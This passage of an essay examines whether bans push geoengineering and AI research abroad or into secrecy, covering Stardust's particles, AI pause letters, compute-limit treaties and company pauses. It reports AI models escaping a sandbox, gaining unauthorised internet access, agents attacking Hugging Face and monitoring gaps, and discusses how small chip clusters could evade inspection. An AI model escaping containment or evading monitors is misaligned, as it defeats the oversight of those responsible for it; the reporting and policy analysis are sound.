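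Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada, an unusually clear case of work that moved elsewhere without becoming secret. The company was still launching balloons in 2025, and paid for them by selling "cooling credits" under the slogan "Make Earth Cool Again" (Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026)). It could hardly have sold the credits while keeping the launches secret.

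In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of chemicals to change the weather, the temperature or the strength of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. Florida's law carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and requires public airports to report aircraft fitted with weather-modification equipment. Many supporters of these bills believed that aircraft trails were part of a secret spraying programme, for which there is no good evidence. Official secrecy about other subjects probably made the story easier to believe.

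These laws have stopped little research because scientists had planned hardly any outdoor experiments in those states. They also cannot keep out particles released elsewhere, since winds in the stratosphere carry particles around the world. Members of the UN biodiversity treaty agreed in 2010 to avoid large-scale geoengineering, but the agreement is not binding, allows small studies and does not include the United States.

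### Stardust

Three Israeli physicists, Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman, founded Stardust Solutions in March 2023. Yedvab and Spector had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. The company is based near Tel Aviv but registered in Delaware, and says it has no affiliation with the Israeli government. It raised $15 million and then, in October 2025, another $60 million in a round led by the American firm Lowercarbon Capital. It is developing reflective particles and systems to spread and monitor them, which it hopes to sell to governments (Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

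For its first years, Stardust would not tell the public what its particles were made of, saying it would publish its results once it had protected its intellectual property. This was ordinary commercial confidentiality for a new business with a product to patent. SCoPEx, by contrast, had planned to use a common mineral and publish everything. Stardust's founders may also have wanted to avoid protests, but no published internal document shows that they did.

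Opposition may have helped the company indirectly. Public funders had seen what happened to SCoPEx, and few were eager to pay for another outdoor experiment. Investors could step in because governments had left so much of the research undone. If so, opposition shifted the research from public to private money, which usually brings more confidentiality. The evidence is only circumstantial, though, because the founders did not come from a halted project.

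Yedvab says he is doing the work because governments may need the technology quickly. He told Marcus it would be "irresponsible" not to prepare it now, and that the worst outcome would be for governments to decide in ten years that they needed it and find the research unfinished. According to Green Prophet, he said investors were backing a "safe and responsible and controlled option".

Douglas MacMartin, who studies solar geoengineering at Cornell University, is among the critics who say that Stardust is moving far too quickly. In March 2026 they complained of a total lack of transparency about its materials, and they do not think a for-profit company should develop a global thermostat. The Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, opposes the technology itself as inherently unpredictable. More disclosure might satisfy some of the complaints about Stardust but would do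 little to change the center's view.

IO+ reported that Stardust planned its first outdoor experiments as early as April 2026, but it is unclear whether they took place. On 14 May the company published a study on manufacturing its particles at industrial scale. According to the study's title, which Fleetwood quotes in full in *Stardust Publishes Full Chemical Blueprint*, the particles are "Submicronic Engineered Amorphous Silica". Amorphous silica is silicon dioxide without a regular crystal structure, and "submicronic" means less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. Outside scientists could now at least begin to examine how such particles might affect the ozone layer or people's lungs.

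The company had always said it would publish, so criticism was not the only reason it did. It also needed to publish something, because a government is unlikely to buy a planetary cooling system whose ingredients independent scientists have not checked.

Some discussion of the field still happens in private, such as a November 2026 meeting of researchers, advocates and funders in Iceland (Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026)). Private meetings are common in science and business, and a journalist was able to report that this one took place. But after Alameda, organisers have good reason to know that people who were not invited may see such a meeting as secretive.

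Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools governments would need before deciding whether to use solar geoengineering. The same tools might let other countries detect an undeclared release. They would work best if scientists everywhere knew exactly what the particles were made of, which gives outsiders a reason to demand details that a company might prefer to keep from its competitors.

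## Artificial intelligence, 2023–2026: the precedents in today's debate

The companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) already sell it around the world, while those working on embryo editing and solar geoengineering have so far sold very little. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the field should slow down. As of early December 2026, no government seems to have passed a general ban, so nobody knows whether one would lead developers to continue the work in secret. The evidence consists of predictions, proposals that draw on older technologies, and a few short, voluntary pauses by companies.

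An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights until it does well at its tasks. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips. Running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference.

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* says that more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, but the laboratories carried on. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed another letter, on "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

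That same month, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nautilus dates wider public fear to September, when many insiders began warning of disaster. Experts raised the alarm first, as they had with recombinant DNA.

### Moving abroad or going into hiding

Opponents of a pause usually predict displacement, meaning that other countries would carry on. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI perhaps "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a stake in this argument, although the same essay calls for slower progress. President Trump has been the loudest opponent of an American slowdown. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that other critics expect Chinese companies to overtake American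 ones.

The fear has some basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide halt before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A scientist at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates told WKAR that the institute's model was also about six months behind the leaders. Neither developer would have to work in secret, because an American ban would not apply to them.

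Hiding would matter more if many countries agreed to stop. Amodei says that any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Scher and colleagues support a ban but also take this risk seriously. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They doubt that any government has a large secret AI facility yet, but think this could change as governments realise what is at stake.

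Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the hardest to inspect. They have large data centres and may refuse to let foreigners in, so the draft treaty would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. That concession may be necessary to reach an agreement, but it would make inspections weakest where a secret project is most likely. An American ban could also exempt intelligence work, as section 8131 did when Congress abolished Total Information Awareness.

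Free Beacon argues that an AI treaty would fail because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. There were five recognised nuclear powers when that treaty began, and four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since. But three of the four, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it. The fourth, North Korea, secretly worked on a bomb while it was a member and later withdrew. Iraq and Libya also ran secret programmes as members, but neither got a bomb. Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so, which Free Beacon credits to American protection of allies rather than to the treaty.

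### What inspectors could see

The usual reply to the prediction is that the equipment for training an advanced model is hard to hide. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, draws up to 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them would need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, as much as tens of thousands of homes. The chips are also hard to make in secret, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

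The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would also bring every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, under monitoring. On their assumptions, one H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a group of N chips would reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (N × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹ ÷ N seconds

| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | How easily inspectors could find them | Time to reach the limit |
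|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably quite easily | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Perhaps with great difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | With difficulty | 2 years |

The owner of about 1,000 chips could exceed the proposed limit on computation in less than two weeks, and inspectors might not find the chips. At present such a training run would achieve little, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that anyone can download, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows.

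Better methods would change that. Each year, researchers have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If this continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today, and is very hard to hide, would need about 1,200 after four years (100,000 ÷ 3⁴) and about 140 after six, when it would be very hard to find. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

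This is why the draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips, including research on better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. The threefold trend comes from years of intense and mostly legal competition, so it might slow under a ban even if some people cheated. But inspectors could hardly rely on a slowdown, because only the researchers who made a secret breakthrough would know that the old limits were out of date.

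Inspectors would also find it harder to tell what a finished model is doing than to detect the training of a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly good enough at AI research for this to matter much. A year later Amodei said that models were helping to build better models across the industry, including at Anthropic. If he is right, a company could obey a ban on large training runs while still using its existing models to search for better methods in an ordinary data centre.

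In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed enforcing a ten-year pause through chip production. Factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and make inference-only chips instead. One of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that even a large number of these chips would not be practically useful for training. The plan would make it much harder to start a secret project from nothing, but many chips that can train models already exist. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring rather than their share of the total. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the hidden stock would shrink over time, and the first years of the pause would be the hardest to police.

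### Lessons from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several give reasons to doubt the value of secrecy. Katja Grace found that Leo Szilard's efforts to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, including his campaign to keep fission results quiet, had limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord, citing the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, expects that the main ideas behind a powerful AI system would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. If so, developers can't plan to leave safety research until just before they build the system, because their lead would be too short. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

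The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. It failed, and according to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reports similar suspicion of American calls to slow AI, which China called a "Cold War tactic". A government that thinks a halt is a trick has a reason to keep working, and to do so secretly if it has signed an agreement.

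The comparison with nuclear technology has limits. Chips, unlike uranium, don't give off radiation that inspectors can detect. A model's weights also have no equivalent in nuclear history, because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. Hatz accepts such differences but thinks nuclear history can still provide warnings and widen the range of policies people are willing to consider.

Scher and colleagues use the precedents more directly, citing the "restricted data" rule of the Atomic Energy Act and the Asilomar meeting of 1975 to support the research restrictions in their proposed AI treaty. Neither is a close match. The Act kept nuclear weapons research secret without stopping it, and the biologists at Asilomar chose their own rules and soon resumed most of their work. The treaty might last for decades, and many of the people it covered would have to give up their line of work.

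The International Science and Technology Center is a more useful precedent. Governments set it up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. A similar scheme for AI might be affordable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. They also propose having inspectors interview researchers, and offering whistleblowers asylum and money. Western governments learned most of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, which suggests that whistleblowers could help.

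The same proposal cites the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests, as a precedent for starting with the largest data centres and adding smaller ones later. But an AI agreement that began with large sites could encourage governments to use small ones, much as the test ban moved testing underground. Scher and colleagues recognise that a gradual start might give countries time to hide chips, and suggest adding the second group of data centres only 30 days after the first.

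### Could the United States classify AI research?

Classification would let the work continue in secret rather than halt it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examined whether American law would allow classification. No agency has standing authority to classify AI research in this way, so Congress would first have to pass a law.

The law would then run into the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and probably covers much AI research. A government order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional unless publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm.

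Only one court has directly considered the "born classified" rule for nuclear data. In 1979 a judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

AI would be a harder case for the government. The judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face came later, but Amodei thinks it did little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit. A licensing system for new models would probably survive in court more easily, as long as it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal.

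Even a lawful classification system might leak badly, because researchers can share a method online in seconds and some can test it on their own computers. That weakens the case for classification, but also the prediction that a ban would create large secret projects, since the people in them could leak too.

### Company secrets

AI companies already withhold a great deal of information, even without a ban. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training computation for only some well-known models, because the companies had not published enough data. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report with redactions. Companies have commercial and security reasons for this secrecy, so it is not evidence that a halt has led them to hide their research.

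The best case for tighter security is for protecting a model's weights. Someone who steals them gets a finished model without paying to train it, and may be able to strip out its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies. Mark and Scher would also keep some research methods secret from terrorists and rival governments.

Critics of secret development worry about concentrated power as well as undetected mistakes. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with very little public oversight.

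These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a company can keep its model weights secure and still tell the public what its models can do and what has gone wrong. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to judge its risks. Good security may help with restraint by keeping a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. But if the company also hides its test results and accidents, outsiders can't judge whether it needs restraining.

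Amodei has proposed a compromise in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. They could publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic has committed to this. The arrangement's value will depend on how narrow the exceptions are, because a company might want to use them to withhold embarrassing findings.

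### The pauses at OpenAI

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

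According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, so for about three weeks outsiders could have believed that the pause was still in force.

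This was a small lapse compared with the Soviet deception, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. But it would have mattered a great deal if other companies had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, because they would have been waiting for a competitor that had already resumed.

The incidents also led to a good deal of disclosure. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They reported several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

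The pauses therefore do little to support the claim about secrecy. OpenAI stopped mainly because its systems had failed, and people knew more about those systems afterwards. The pauses were also short and voluntary, so the company had little reason to cheat.

### Anthropic's delay

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next leading model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

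Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' abilities to safety work. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next one.

The six-week delay may achieve much less than the 14-day rule, even though it sounds stronger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compared the two using a forecasting model. The model's estimate was that the delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule as AI took over more of the research, the rule would put off full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

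These are median results from very uncertain forecasts, but the difference makes sense. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the big training run is on hold, so the run starts later but with better methods. Outsiders who watch only the largest data centres may therefore overestimate how much a halt slows progress.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) makes a related distinction between stopping only the largest training runs and also stopping small-scale research into new abilities. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander's essay against pauses by a single company. Irving defends a limited pause, in which the company moves its researchers to safety and product work and starts again if its rivals don't follow. But he concedes that companies would find it hard to act on a conditional promise, because the evidence about what others are doing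 would be ambiguous. Late announcements like OpenAI's would make that evidence more ambiguous.

### Release and development

A halt to release stops customers from using a model, but the company can still improve it and use it in its own research. A full halt to development would prevent both. The distinction matters for safety because the model that escaped at OpenAI in the summer had never been released.

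Stopping only the release also makes AI less visible, even if everyone obeys. Once a model is on sale, independent researchers can test it and journalists can report on its failures. If the company uses it only internally, researchers and journalists depend on what the company or its chosen evaluators tell them. Free Beacon says that Trump, who had favoured a hands-off approach, turned to limiting the release of some models in the summer of 2026 because of their implications for cybersecurity. That may have kept dangerous tools from criminals, but it would not have prevented an accident inside a laboratory.

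In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says his proposed laws should let governments block internal training and use of AI models as well as commercial releases. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

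They disagree more sharply about a real halt. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume only as fast as it needed to keep its lead, so he too accepts that an American pause could not last long on its own. They differ largely on whether stopping first would make China more willing to negotiate, which none of the 2026 pauses tested.

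### A ban that nobody has tried

According to Nautilus, the American and Chinese governments have both so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would ban the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States and related exports. If it passed, some companies would probably try to build abroad. They would not need to hide new data centres in a country that allowed them, so the bill would be a better test of whether bans push work abroad than of whether they push it into secrecy.

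Even voluntary slowdowns have met resistance. In September 2026 four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Smaller companies told WKAR that a freeze would protect the leaders from competition. These smaller companies have a motive to keep working during a pause, but so far they have objected in public. The lawsuit may discourage companies from discussing safety with each other, which is one reason Amodei wants limited exemptions from competition law.

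Some people in the field worry that a halt to AI development would be too hard to end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people would still want the benefits of AI. She also disagrees with colleagues who seem to treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken". That attitude could lead to secrecy even without a ban, as it did with the cloud experiment in Alameda.
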